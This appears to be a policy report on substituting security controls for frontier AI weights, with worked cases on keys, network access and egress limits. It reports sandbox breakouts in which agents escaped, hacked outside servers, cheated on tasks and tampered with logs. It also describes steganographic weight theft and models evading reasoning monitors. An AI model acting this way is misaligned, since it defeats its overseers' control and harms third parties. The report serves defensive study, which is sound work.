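| An employee plugs in an infected memory stick | Works if the employee obeys | Blocks the stick |
| An insider copies files to a memory stick | Forbids it but can't stop it | Blocks the stick |
| A malicious cable poses as a keyboard | Works if the policy covers cables and the employee obeys | May fail if the software still accepts keyboards |
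| Someone starts the computer from a memory stick | Forbids it but can't stop it | Fails, because the software isn't running yet |

The substitute is clearly better against memory sticks in normal use, but it leaves gaps on the last two routes. The developer could close them by allowing only individually approved keyboards and by locking the setting that lets a computer start from an external device. The full substitute would then consist of three controls. A developer that had only written "we disable USB ports, which is stronger than a policy" would have missed these gaps.

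The change may also create new routes for data to leave. Employees who can't use memory sticks may send files through personal cloud accounts, which are harder for the security team to monitor. Technicians will need exceptions for repairs, and an insider could ask for one. The developer therefore has to explain who grants exceptions and how quickly they end.

Shared points of failure are harder to find. The management software in this example may also install security updates, which Appendix 4 lists as a separate measure. An intruder who takes over that software could switch the ports back on and stop the updates, so two controls that look independent in the Model Report would fail together.

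A single accident can defeat several safeguards at once, so together they may give far less protection than their number suggests. *Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks* (Ee, O'Brien and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of an American B-52 bomber that broke up over North Carolina in January 1961 and released two nuclear bombs, one of which began its detonation process. That bomb had four safety mechanisms. The fall disengaged one and the break-up of the aircraft made two others ineffective, so only a single switch prevented a nuclear explosion.

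A shared weakness can make two controls fail together much more often, even if each control's own failure rate stays the same. Suppose two controls each fail in 10 percent of attacks. If they fail independently, both fail in 1 percent of attacks. If a shared weakness disables both in 5 percent of attacks and their other failures are independent, both fail in about 5.3 percent, roughly five times as often.

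Tests can check some of these claims. Suppose a developer has 3,000 computers and its testers find no open ports in a random sample of 60. When n trials produce no failures, the upper limit on the failure rate, at 95 percent confidence, is roughly 3/n. Here that is 5 percent, so as many as 150 computers could still have open ports. The developer could check the settings of all 3,000 automatically, but it would still need hands-on tests to confirm that the settings work as intended.

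The argument should expire when its assumptions change. Suitable triggers include a new type of computer, a different management system, a published attack on the current one, or a higher security goal. A fixed expiry date is also sensible, since people may miss a trigger.

The developer also needs to name someone who will keep the substitute working. Measure 8.1 of the Code requires signatories to allocate responsibility for managing systemic risks across the organisation. One acceptable arrangement is to give the monitoring role to a senior executive who doesn't run research or product development. The same separation would be useful here, because a manager whose project becomes faster or cheaper with the substitute shouldn't be the one who accepts the remaining risk.

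### Setting out the claims as an assurance case

An assurance case is a structured argument that a system has a particular property in a particular setting. When the property is safety, engineers call it a safety case. The author divides one main claim into narrower claims until evidence can support each directly. The author also states the assumptions and explains why the narrower claims together establish the main one.

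For the USB ports, the main claim would be that the substitute reduces the risk from portable devices enough to meet the security goal. It could rest on four narrower claims:

- Every route that the policy addressed now has a working block. The evidence is the comparison of routes, the computers' settings and the test results.
- The developer has blocked any new routes that the substitute opens. The evidence is a review of exceptions and of uploads to cloud accounts.
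- No single failure disables the substitute together with the other controls on the same route. The evidence is a map of the systems on which each control depends.
- The developer will notice if the substitute stops working. The evidence is a daily report of port settings, which the responsible manager has to act on.

This layout makes it easier for reviewers to identify exactly which claim they dispute. A reviewer might accept the test results but reject the claim about single failures because the map leaves out the management software. Reviewers could easily miss that omission in a long narrative justification.

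An assurance case can also seem stronger than it is. Its author usually wants approval, so they tend to look for supporting evidence, and even a neatly structured case can omit a claim that nobody thought of. One remedy is to record the strongest objections beside each claim, with the developer's replies. Another is to ask people who weren't involved in choosing the substitute to look for missing attack routes, and to reward them for finding any.

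A developer that had to write a full case for every small change might keep inferior listed measures to avoid the work. The Code's principle of proportionality applies to the detail of documentation, so a case can be shorter when less is at stake. A page or two might be enough to justify a different control for USB ports on computers that can't reach the weights. A developer that replaces confidential computing should expect to write a much longer case.

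### Comparing controls one at a time

Even a well-argued substitution can weaken security if the developer compares the new control with each listed measure separately. Suppose two measures protect the same route, each stops 80 percent of attacks, and they fail independently. Together they let through 4 percent. If the developer replaces both with one control that stops 90 percent, the new control is better than either old one alone, but the route now lets through 10 percent of attacks, two and a half times as many as before.

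The developer has counted one substitute twice. The wording of Measure 6.2 doesn't rule this out, because a single control could achieve two objectives. PCI DSS deals with a related problem by requiring compensating controls to go "above and beyond" its other requirements. For example, a business that sends administrators' passwords unencrypted can't claim that complex passwords make up for the missing encryption. Complex passwords can still be intercepted, and the standard already requires them.

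The payment-card rule lets a business count a control that the standard requires in another area, as long as that control isn't already required for the item under review. A similar rule would suit the Code. Appendix 4 already lists monitoring tools on all networks and devices, so a developer that cites them as a substitute for something else should show that the tools block the route in question and explain what would happen if they failed. The developer could also keep one register of all its substitutions, so that a reviewer can see when several depend on the same control.

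NIST suggests grouping controls by their common purpose, such as secure remote login, and assessing what the group achieves. It notes that assessors have traditionally passed or failed each control individually, although one control's failure may not affect the protection the organisation needs. Assessing the group can help a developer as well as its critics, because a substitute that is weaker than the listed measure may be adequate if other controls cover the same attack route and don't share its weaknesses.

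Groups of controls are harder to compare, however, because the developer has to understand how the controls depend on one another, and the number of possible combinations grows quickly. With 25 listed measures there are 300 pairs, before counting larger groups. It would be more practical to follow each attack route from start to finish and check which controls an attacker would meet.

### Attackers who look for the weak point

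Engineers can often estimate how reliable a part is from how often similar parts have failed. A security control's past record may be a poor guide to its future performance, because attackers can study the system and choose the worst moment to attack. This is particularly true if nobody capable has yet tried to defeat the control.

Averages are misleading for the same reason. Suppose an attack has a 1 percent chance of success on each of four routes to the weights and a 40 percent chance on a fifth. An attacker who picked a route at random would succeed 8.8 percent of the time, but one who studied the company first would take the fifth route and succeed 40 percent of the time. A substitute that improves the average but leaves one route weak may help only against careless attackers.

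This also limits what tests of a substitute can prove. If 300 attempts to defeat it all fail, the 3/n rule gives a failure rate of at most 1 percent, but only for attacks like the ones the testers tried. It doesn't cover a criminal group with a new technique. Listed measures have the same problem, although many more people have usually had the chance to look for flaws in established ones such as encryption.

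The most useful tests are therefore run by people who know how the substitute works and have time to change their methods when the first ones fail. Their skills and resources should be close to those of the attackers in the security goal. That is feasible if the goal is to stop a lone hacker, but few developers could hire a team equal to a leading intelligence agency. A developer that aims to stop such an agency should give less weight to tests the substitute passes, and should consider keeping the listed control alongside the substitute if the two are compatible.

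## Three substitutions worked through

The three cases below run from easy to hard. All are hypothetical, although Anthropic has published details of two controls in the last one. In each case, the developer aims to stop crime syndicates and insiders, the attackers in RAND's class OC3.

### Encryption keys in a separate module

The first developer wants to change where it keeps the key that decrypts its stored weights. The Code names a Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a security chip inside an individual server. The developer runs its model on 2,000 servers and doesn't want to manage the key on a chip in each one. It proposes using a hardware security module instead, a separate tamper-resistant device that holds keys for many servers. It could buy its own modules or rent a cloud company's key service, which usually runs on similar devices.

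A data key encrypts the weights, and a master key, which never leaves the module, encrypts the data key. When a server needs to load the model, it sends the encrypted data key to the module. The module checks that the server has permission, decrypts the data key and returns it over a protected connection.

NIST covers both kinds of device in its report on hardware-enabled security, but they don't block the same attacks.

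| Attack route | Key on each server's TPM | Key in a separate module |
|---|---|---|
| A thief removes a disk | Blocks it | Blocks it |
| A thief removes a whole server | Weaker, because the key leaves with the server | Blocks it, because the server can no longer reach the module |
| An intruder starts a server with altered software | The chip can withhold the key | Fails unless the module checks the software |
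| An intruder copies a server's login details to another machine | The details don't unlock the chip | Fails unless the module checks which machine is asking |
| An intruder takes over a key administrator's account | Exposes few servers at a time | May expose every copy at once |

The developer can close two of these gaps by making each server prove its identity and what software it is running before it receives the data key. Each server's TPM can supply that evidence, so the TPMs would stay in use but no longer store the key. NIST calls the physical platform the first layer of any layered defence, and a module that gave the key to any server with the right password would not check that layer.

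Closing the last gap requires a rule that two administrators must approve any change to who can obtain the key. A cloud key service adds another risk if the same company also stores the encrypted weights, because one compromised account there might expose both the key and the weights. The developer could avoid this by keeping the master key in a module it controls.

The key deserves this much attention because a 256-bit key is only 32 bytes long, and no limit on network traffic would stop 32 bytes from leaving. Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues (2025) point out in *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* that an attacker who has copied an encrypted backup only needs to get the key out as well.

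Testers can check the arrangement by requesting the key from a server with altered software, from an unapproved machine with copied login details, and from a single administrator's account. All three requests should fail and trigger an alert.

If they do, the substitute achieves the objective of preventing unauthorised access to the weights in transport and at rest. It also protects better than the listed measure against the theft of a whole server. The developer still has to justify the substitute in the Model Report, but a page or two should be enough. The AI Office should reject the substitute if it lacks the checks on servers.

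### Device checks in place of network authentication

The second developer has no office network. Its staff work from home or at rented desks and reach every internal tool over the internet. For each request, a gateway checks the user's identity, the device's certificate and whether the device has its latest updates, then decides whether that person may use that tool.

The developer therefore wants to leave out 802.1X, a standard for controlling who can join a local network. With 802.1X, someone who plugs a laptop into an office network can't reach anything until a central server accepts the laptop's credentials.

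Using the gateway to make up for the missing control counts the gateway twice. The European Commission's text lists 802.1X and zero-trust architecture in the same measure, so the developer already has to check every request. The Code doesn't forbid counting a control twice, but here it leaves the developer with one layer where the measure requires two.

A better argument is that the attack 802.1X blocks is no longer possible. The standard stops strangers from gaining access by connecting to the company's network, and this company has no such network. The developer has to show that none of its systems trusts a device because of its location. Testers could connect an ordinary laptop at a rented desk and confirm that it can reach only what any stranger on the internet can reach. They should also search for forgotten tools that accept connections bypassing the gateway.

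Malicious software on an approved laptop would get past either control. On an office network it could then probe other machines, whereas the gateway limits it to the tools that the laptop's owner may use. The gateway therefore protects better against this attack, if it checks every request. If it checked the device only at login and sessions lasted 12 hours, an intruder who took over a session could use it until it ended, even if the device would no longer pass the check.

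The change also creates new risks. Anyone on the internet can attack the gateway, so a single flaw in it could be serious. The system that manages user accounts may also issue the device certificates and run the multi-factor authentication. An intruder who controlled it could register their own laptop as an approved device, and three apparently separate checks would fail together. The developer should require two people to approve changes to that system and have outsiders test the gateway regularly.

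The argument doesn't cover the whole company, because a developer without an office network still has a network in its data centre. Someone who connected a device there might reach the servers that hold the weights. The developer needs to authenticate devices on that network or block this route in another way, such as by disabling unused network sockets and making servers verify each other before they exchange data. If it rents the data centre, it needs evidence that the owner does this.

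The substitution is therefore acceptable for staff access, but not for the data centre unless the developer makes a separate case for it. The approval should lapse if the company opens an office with its own network.

### Fewer people and a second approval

The third developer serves a model with one trillion weights on machines that don't support confidential computing, which would isolate the weights from the rest of the machine while the model runs. It proposes to limit the data leaving its network, authorise very few people to access the weights, and require a second person to approve each access request. The objective is to prevent unauthorised access to the weights during use.

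This proposal also counts some controls twice, because Appendix 4 already lists limits on output rates and on the number of people with direct access. Only the second approval and the limit on the whole network's traffic would be new.

Anthropic uses both of these, but *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes them as additions to the company's existing controls, so its use of them isn't an example of this substitution. An employee who needs access to the weights must log in with a physical security key, give a reason and get a second person's approval at the time of the request. The permission expires automatically. Anthropic says this makes it less likely that an intruder who takes over one account will reach the weights.

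Limiting the number of authorised people and requiring a second approval both reduce the risk of theft. Suppose, with invented figures, that each authorised person has a 1 percent chance of becoming willing to steal in a given year, independently of the others. The chance that at least one does is about 40 percent with 50 authorised people and about 10 percent with ten. If a theft needs two such people among the ten, the chance falls to about 0.4 percent.

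The last figure assumes that an honest approver always refuses a dishonest request. If busy approvers grant one such request in five, the figure rises to about 2.3 percent, and it rises further if the thief can keep asking. The chances may not be independent either, since a criminal group that has bribed one engineer can ask that engineer to recruit another.

A second approval prevents some unauthorised access, but only by people who must request access to the weights. An intruder who exploits a flaw in the server's software doesn't submit a request, and the serving software reads the weights continuously without anyone's approval.

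### How long a copy takes to leave

An egress limit is supposed to deal with the intruder who has already reached the weights. The time a theft takes is:

time = size of the copy ÷ rate available to the thief

One trillion weights at one byte each take up 1 terabyte. Copying them out takes 100 seconds at 10 gigabytes per second and about 11.6 days at 1 megabyte per second. The table shows how much other assumptions change the transfer time.

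| Situation | Size of the copy | Rate available to the thief | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| No effective limit | 1 TB | 10 GB per second | 100 seconds |
| Limit of 1 MB per second on the whole network | 1 TB | 1 MB per second | 11.6 days |
| Same limit, with the copy compressed to half its size | 0.5 TB | 1 MB per second | 5.8 days |
| Limit of 1 MB per second on each of 100 servers | 1 TB | 100 MB per second | 2.8 hours |
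| Same 100 servers, with the copy compressed | 0.5 TB | 100 MB per second | 1.4 hours |
| Limit of 20 MB per second, with customers using 11.6 | 1 TB | 8.4 MB per second | 33 hours |

The thief can compress the copy by storing each weight in half a byte. This makes the weights less precise, but the model usually still works, with some loss of quality. The developer should therefore calculate how long it would take to steal the smallest useful copy, rather than its own larger files.

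Having several exits is an even bigger problem. Rinberg and colleagues describe an attacker who compromises 10,000 servers and sends one ten-thousandth of the weights from each. If every server had its own limit of 1 megabyte per second, the total would be 10 gigabytes per second, and the theft would take 100 seconds, the same as with no effective limit. A limit on the total also has to cover backup systems and maintenance connections.

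A limit on outgoing data must also leave room for customers' answers. Rinberg and colleagues use the example of a service that sends out 1,000 gigabytes a day, an average of about 11.6 megabytes per second. A limit of 1 megabyte per second would block most of that traffic. The developer has to set the limit above the traffic in its busiest hour, and a thief can use whatever capacity customers leave free.

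A company that needs two days to notice unusual traffic and another day to stop it would interrupt an 11.6-day theft about a quarter of the way through, but a 2.8-hour theft would be over long before the company noticed it.

A limit could also work without an alarm if the theft took so long that the model was no longer worth stealing. Epoch AI estimates that open models catch up with the best closed ones in about four months. To make the theft of a compressed copy take that long, the developer would have to limit the thief to about 48 kilobytes per second, or roughly 4 gigabytes a day. That is about 0.4 percent of the traffic in the example, so no limit on total traffic could be that low while the service was running.

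Anthropic's report gives no rate for its own limits on outbound data. In May 2025 the company called them "preliminary" and more experimental than its other controls. It expected the limits to become low enough over time that stealing weights undetected would be very difficult, even for an attacker who had otherwise compromised its systems. It also said that it might eventually have to keep weights on networks with no outside connection. Setting the limits had already helped the company detect and respond to attacks, because it had to work out how data was leaving its systems. In a shorter announcement, Anthropic said that security systems could block suspicious traffic when unusual bandwidth use indicated a possible theft.

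This is useful evidence that a large developer can operate egress limits, but it doesn't show how long a theft from Anthropic would have taken. A developer that relies on such limits in a Model Report should give the AI Office the total rate, the exceptions and the results of a practice theft.

### Weights hidden in ordinary answers

A thief who controls the server running the model can hide the weights in the model's answers to customers. An accomplice with an ordinary account collects the answers and extracts the weights. The answers may read normally, and total traffic need not rise.

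Rinberg and colleagues, one of whom works at Anthropic, designed a way to detect this. A language model calculates a probability for each possible next token and uses a pseudo-random number to choose one. That number comes from a starting value called a seed. Anyone with the same model, prompt and seed can repeat the calculation and see which token an honest server should have chosen. A server that hides data has to choose different tokens at least some of the time.

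Their system works as follows:

1. A separate computer logs every prompt, answer and seed.
2. A trusted verification server picks a random sample of the answers and runs the same model on them. It can check all the tokens in an answer in a single pass, which takes much less computing than writing the answer did.
3. It estimates how likely an honest server would have been to choose each token, and flags those that are too unlikely.

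The check can't require an exact match, because small rounding differences between computers sometimes change which token an honest server chooses. In the experiments, this could happen at about 2 percent of tokens. A thief can hide data only where the verifier would accept more than one token. A choice between two acceptable tokens carries one bit, and a choice among eight carries three. Without any check, the thief could choose from the whole vocabulary and hide about 16 bits in each token.

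Rinberg and colleagues tested four open models with 3 billion to 30 billion parameters on 500 prompts from real conversations, with answers of up to 500 tokens. On the largest model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, the check cut the information a thief could hide to less than 0.5 percent, which would make a theft at least 200 times slower. In their example of a 1-terabyte model and 1,000 gigabytes of traffic a day, the theft would take more than 200 days instead of about one. Compressing the copy to half its size would bring that down to about 100 days, slightly less than the four months above.

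The researchers calculated the most data any thief could send without using a token that the check would flag. They didn't stage thefts and count how many they caught, so the study has no detection rate in the usual sense. If their assumptions hold, this limit is stronger evidence than a test against a few known tricks. They also calculated how many answers to check. If 1 percent of answers contain hidden data, a random sample of 460 has a 99 percent chance of including at least one of them.

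The false-alarm rate is less clear. The paper's abstract gives it as below 1 percent, while its introduction gives it as 0.01 percent. The difference matters because the rate applies to each token. If false alarms were independent, a rate of 0.01 percent would flag at least one token in about 5 percent of honest 500-token answers, and a rate of 1 percent would do so in more than 99 percent. At that rate, a developer would have to look for unusual numbers of flags rather than investigate each one. Rinberg and colleagues leave open how best to combine the flags.

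Hidden data may also be harder to detect in a large commercial service. More variation in a model's answers gives a thief more room to hide data. When the researchers sent one prompt with the same seed to OpenAI's 4o-mini 1,000 times, the answers diverged at about 5 percent of the points they compared. When they repeated the experiment with a Llama model on their own equipment, the figure was 0.2 percent. The model in this example is also about 33 times larger than the largest one they tested.

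The calculation assumes that the thief can't alter the logs, influence the seeds, predict which answers the verifier will check or take over the verification server. It also assumes no side channels, such as data hidden in the timing of answers. Rinberg and colleagues say their method only detects hidden messages and can't protect weights on its own. But a developer could block some of these messages by holding back each answer until it passes the check.

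### Slower theft doesn't prevent access

Output checks would make the third developer's proposal much stronger against theft. However, the objective is to prevent unauthorised access to the weights, and an intruder who reads them in a server's memory has that access before any data leaves the building.

An egress limit wouldn't stop an intruder who controls the server from changing the weights to plant a backdoor, because that removes nothing. The intruder could also run the model there without its safeguards and take away only the answers. At a limit of 1 megabyte per second, a 20-kilobyte set of instructions for a weapon would get out in a fiftieth of a second. An insider could bypass the limit entirely by copying the weights to a portable drive and walking out with it.

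The listed measure also has weaknesses. According to the Confidential Computing Consortium's *Confidential Workload Governance* (2025), trusted execution environments alone provide only some of the properties needed to protect code and data in use, and adding attestation may not be enough either. The table compares the two approaches on the main routes.

| Attack route | Confidential computing | The developer's substitute |
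|---|---|---|
| An intruder with administrator rights reads the server's memory | Blocks it if the isolation holds | Doesn't block it, but slows removal |
| One authorised employee asks for a copy | Depends on what the approved software allows | Blocks it if the second person refuses |
| Two employees work together | Blocks it unless they can change the approved software | Doesn't block it, but slows removal |
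| The serving software contains a function that exports the weights | Doesn't block it | Slows removal |
| Someone carries out a drive with weights copied from memory | Blocks the copying if the isolation holds | Doesn't block it |

The two approaches mostly protect against different failures. Confidential computing keeps intruders away from the weights, while egress limits give the developer more time to respond if that isolation fails or the approved software is at fault. Developers should use both if they can afford to.

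The third proposal fails as a substitute under Measure 6.2 because it leaves the first route in the table open. The developer couldn't fix this by showing that a thief would need 200 days, because that is evidence about removal.

The same controls may still help the developer meet its security goal. A crime syndicate that wants to sell the weights has to get them out, and a combination of low limits, fast detection and output checks might well prevent that. The developer can use evidence of this in its Model Report to argue that the remaining risk of theft is acceptable. It would need other evidence about sabotage and about misuse of the model on its own servers.

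The developer may not have to propose a substitute if it can argue that isolation isn't "appropriate" for this model, perhaps because the model's capabilities are modest and changing the hardware would take a year. But it would still have to achieve the security objective, so this argument would only save it some paperwork.

To solve that problem, the developer has to block access to memory by other means. It could remove all staff logins from the servers that run the model, require two people to approve any software installed there, and disable the tools that copy memory. It could then ask testers to break into one of those servers and try to read the weights. These steps would make a much better case that the substitute protects against insiders and ordinary criminals. An intruder who exploits an unknown flaw in the operating system might still get through, and confidential computing is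 hardest to replace against this kind of attack.

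## Containing the model itself and widening access in stages

AI models have begun to find previously unknown software flaws that could let an intruder past a developer's controls. In expert-led tests, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra found such flaws in a browser and in the core of an operating system and built working attacks on them, according to InfoQ's *GPT-6 Astra Is the First Model OpenAI Classifies as Critical for Cybersecurity* (2026). A developer therefore has to protect its systems from its own model as well as from people. It also has to decide who else may use such a model and how soon.

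### Why a model counts as an insider

Insiders are dangerous because they already have access to the developer's systems. A model that writes code or runs experiments on those systems may also have permission to read files, run programs and use passwords. It could misuse that access without a human insider's motives, such as a grudge or a bribe, because training rewards models for completing tasks, and a model may learn to earn the reward in ways its developer never intended. Researchers call this reward hacking.

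Most defences against human insiders don't carry over to models. A background check can't screen a model, and a model may recognise an integrity test as a test. A developer also runs many copies of a model at once, so a weakness that one copy finds can help all the others if they can communicate.

The Code's listed measure against self-exfiltration is a sandbox, such as a virtual machine (a simulated computer running on a real one). The model usually runs elsewhere, on the servers that hold its weights. It sends commands to the virtual machine, which runs them and returns the results. A harmful command should then damage only the simulated computer, which the developer can delete.

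To prevent self-exfiltration, the sandbox has to keep those commands away from the weights, the internet and any system that could reach either. Complete isolation would be safest, but useful work often needs something from outside, such as a software library. The sandbox can't be more secure than the least secure system it is allowed to connect to.

### The breakout of July 2026

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes an incident that happened while the company was measuring how well its models could attack software. The models being tested had weaker safeguards than the versions customers use, and one internal research model caused most of the trouble. Its agents (copies of the model that work on tasks by themselves) should have had no internet access and no contact with one another. But their sandboxes were connected to an internal OpenAI service that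 supplied software packages, and that service could reach the internet.

The agents found previously unknown flaws in the service, then used it to leave each other messages and to reach the internet. While looking for answers to their test questions, they broke into servers at Hugging Face. By 19 July they also had full administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters.

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes OpenAI's failure to act on several signs before the break-in. In late May, about six weeks before the break-in, one of its teams saw agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet. The staff who dealt with an outage of the package service in early July didn't know how much the agents had been communicating. They rebuilt the service and restarted the tests, and by 8 July the agents were in contact again. An OpenAI alert led to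 an investigation on 19 July, three days after Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion.

The company concluded that the incident was as much a failure of alignment as of security, according to CyberScoop's *OpenAI*. Alignment means how far a model behaves as its developer intends. The test included 198 tasks, out of 898, that no OpenAI model had solved, and 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed with each other were among those 198. Agents that couldn't succeed honestly kept looking for another way. Some refused to join the attack and a few tried to obstruct it, but the rest carried on.

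OpenAI also found that its monitors, which check a model's written reasoning for signs of misconduct, weren't running on these tests. It calculated that its current monitors would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in. That estimate is probably too favorable, because OpenAI had improved the monitors using lessons from the same incident.

Three outside researchers, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), spent a total of six days at OpenAI and published their own findings in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. In a summary under the same title, Greenblatt (2026) wrote that about 1,200 agents in separate sandboxes had used the message board. Within four hours the agents had a way to cheat on every task. They then spent days trying to make the scoring program accept the results, and tried to tamper with logs. According to OpenAI, this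 effort was pointless because its scoring program didn't make the check they expected.

At OpenAI's request, the review covered only 7 to 13 July (Fortune, *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face*, 2026). The review therefore supports OpenAI's account of how the agents behaved that week, but not its account of the missed warnings in May or of most of the later intrusion into its own network.

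OpenAI has since redesigned its research networks so that one compromised machine or service shouldn't open a path to the internet. It requires monitoring the model's reasoning whenever it trains or tests a tool-using model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. For the most severe alerts, staff should pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

Other developers had similar problems. According to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026), Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that three of its models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured evaluations dating back to April. A malicious software package from one of the models ran on 15 systems. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach 'Critical' Cyber Threshold* also mentions incidents at Meta. A fairly ordinary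 model can escape a misconfigured test through a connection that the testers wrongly think they have closed.

### Testing a sandbox against the model inside it

The agents got out even though OpenAI appeared to meet the Code's requirement by using the listed measure and testing it. A developer therefore can't show that it has met an objective just by pointing to a control in Appendix 4. It has to show that people or models have tried hard to defeat the control and failed, which is the same evidence it would need for a substitute.

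In the incident OpenAI described, the agents gained internet access and administrator rights on an internal cluster. A model would need much the same access to copy out its own weights. OpenAI's account doesn't report that any model did this, so the incident isn't a known case of self-exfiltration.

The number of agents also affects the result. Suppose, with an invented figure, that each agent independently has a 0.1 percent chance of finding a way out. In a trial with 20 agents, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 2 percent, so the sandbox would probably pass. With 1,200 agents the chance is about 70 percent, and one success is enough if that agent can tell the others how it got out.

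Computing power matters for a similar reason. Agents using an exceptional amount of it for reasoning were the main cause of the July incident. The European Commission anticipated this problem in the recitals of its text, which call on signatories to consider the computing resources available to a running model and the software around it, because both can change how well a safeguard works.

A sandbox that contains one model may not contain the next. IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* reports that a configuration error gave a research model in training limited internet access on 20 September, and that OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days. The company had already spent two months strengthening its isolation. A monitor caught the model this time, which is an improvement on July.

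OpenAI then had its strongest models attack its defences. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* reports that the models escaped from hardened virtual machines, found new paths to the internet and communicated across tasks that should have been separate. It is much better for a developer to discover such gaps itself. Still, the Code's example of a sandbox is a virtual machine, and these results show that even a hardened one may not be enough for a model of this ability.

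Proportionality therefore has to apply to the strength of a sandbox, not only to whether the developer has one. A developer should retest the sandbox before running a more capable model, adding a tool or greatly increasing the number of agents. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposes structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run (training by reward) continues. One of its guidelines is to attack the sandbox with saved versions of the model from the same run, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. The attacker is then nearly as capable as the model the sandbox has to contain, although that model may improve before the next test.

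### Three stages from training to release

Risks now arise during development as well as after release, and *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), argues that progress has outpaced several of the practices for managing them. The scheme in OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026, accordingly begins with training. It combines alignment, sandboxing, safeguards that block actions, and monitoring. The mix changes over three stages, with a safety review before a model moves to the next.

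| Stage | Isolation | Monitoring | Alignment evidence | System controls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research | Strongest: no live internet, and sandboxes inside several network boundaries | A second model checks the first and can have it stopped | Incomplete, because alignment training may not have finished | Restricted permissions and a central stop system |
| Internal deployment | Looser: staff can connect the model to the internet, code and internal systems | Real-time checks for evasion of restrictions and for data leaving | Carries more weight, because the model can do more damage | Safeguards that block unsafe actions |
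| External deployment | Weakest: customers choose many of the connections | Checks for misuse and misaligned behavior across many users | Includes experience from internal use | Safety classifiers and automatic review of actions |

During research, OpenAI assumes that the model may misbehave and tries to keep it contained. If monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet, the work stops automatically, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026).

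A central system called Control Room can also halt any research task within 35 seconds of an order. The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель* explains that each task has its own identifier, and the software that runs the model must get permission from Control Room before the model produces an answer. Once staff or a monitor stop the task, Control Room refuses permission. The delay occurs because servers keep recent permissions for a short time. If Control Room itself fails, every request to a frontier research model fails too, so an attacker can't keep a model running by disabling Control Room.

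A fast stop can usefully supplement an egress limit, but it is a poor replacement for one. In 35 seconds, only 35 megabytes of a 1-terabyte model could leave at 1 megabyte per second, but 350 gigabytes, about a third of the model, could leave at 10 gigabytes per second. The 35 seconds also start at the order to stop, not at the start of the misconduct, and a program that the model has already launched might continue after the model stops producing output.

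In internal deployment, OpenAI relaxes the isolation so that employees can use the model for real work. IT之家 reports that staff can give it access to the wider internet, the messaging service Slack, company code and internal infrastructure. OpenAI then relies more on the model's alignment, blocking safeguards and real-time monitoring. A signatory that made the same change might be replacing a listed measure. If it relies on monitoring and alignment instead of the sandbox to prevent self-exfiltration, it should treat them as alternative measures and justify them in its Model Report.

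The third stage adds scale. If a released model carries out 10 million actions a day and one in a million is seriously harmful, that is about ten harmful actions a day, though a test of 10,000 actions would most likely have found none. The developer can't supervise each customer, so automated checks have to block most of the harm.

### How much alignment evidence can support

Each step in relaxing isolation depends on evidence that the model will behave well outside the sandbox. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* describes three ways to obtain it: fixed tests for known kinds of misconduct, observation of real use, and other AI agents that search for situations where the model misbehaves. In one internal case, an employee told an agent not to send Slack messages, and the agent took this to include security alerts and disabled them. A fixed test could easily have missed that failure, since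 few people would have thought to test for it.

All three methods have gaps. A model may detect that a test is artificial and change its behavior. Observing real use covers only the tasks people give the model, and safeguards that block bad actions also hide what the model would have done without them. An agent searching for failures can find some but cannot show that it has found them all. OpenAI accepts that evidence good enough for one generation of models may not be for the next.

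Evidence from recent models supports that warning. InfoQ reports that OpenAI found Astra's written reasoning substantially harder to monitor than that of earlier models. Its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, showed more signs of recognising tests and was better at evading this monitoring in some tests. thezvi, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes these findings from OpenAI's documentation and argues that this kind of monitoring may soon have little value where it matters most. That is a prediction, and monitors can still check actions as well as reasoning. But a developer that loosens a sandbox because its monitors are good has to confirm that they still work on the new model.

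The reviews between stages also depend on who conducts them. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company's 2025 safety policy, an internal group of leaders recommends safeguards. OpenAI's management can reject the recommendations, and a board committee oversees the decisions. An internal review can catch honest mistakes, but management may be less strict when a delay would make the company lose its lead. Monitoring also requires extra computing during development, which eWeek puts at about 20 percent.

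### Opening a model to wider groups

Under staged access, the developer first admits a small group of users whose identity and purpose it has checked, and often switches off some functions for everyone else. It watches how they use the model, fixes what goes wrong, and then admits more people or restores more functions. Expanding gradually limits how many people a mistake can affect. The Code suggests user access as one trigger point for new, lighter evaluations, so a signatory could schedule one before each expansion.

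Anthropic used this approach for Claude Mythos, a model that is very good at finding flaws in software. From April 2026 it limited access to about 50 partners, including Microsoft, Apple and Google, through Project Glasswing. These partners found more than 10,000 serious, previously unknown flaws, according to R&D World (2026). Mozilla fixed 271 vulnerabilities in one version of its Firefox browser, more than ten times as many as an earlier Claude model had found. Cloudflare found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them of high or critical severity.

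These figures are good evidence that early access helps defenders. They are much weaker evidence about whether wider access would be safe, which depends on how many of the flaws remain unfixed, whether partners kept their accounts secure, and whether any partners misused the model. R&D World gives no standard that a wider release would have had to meet.

When OpenAI first released Astra, it limited both who could use the model and what they could do with it. On 1 September it said a broad release would follow soon, but only a limited group of testers would get the model's full cyber capabilities (Fried, *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber capabilities*, 2026). Two days later it released the model to selected organisations and planned to add paying ChatGPT users and business customers within days (OpenAI, *GPT-6 Astra*, 2026). It intended to loosen the cyber restrictions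 later through a separate programme called Daybreak.

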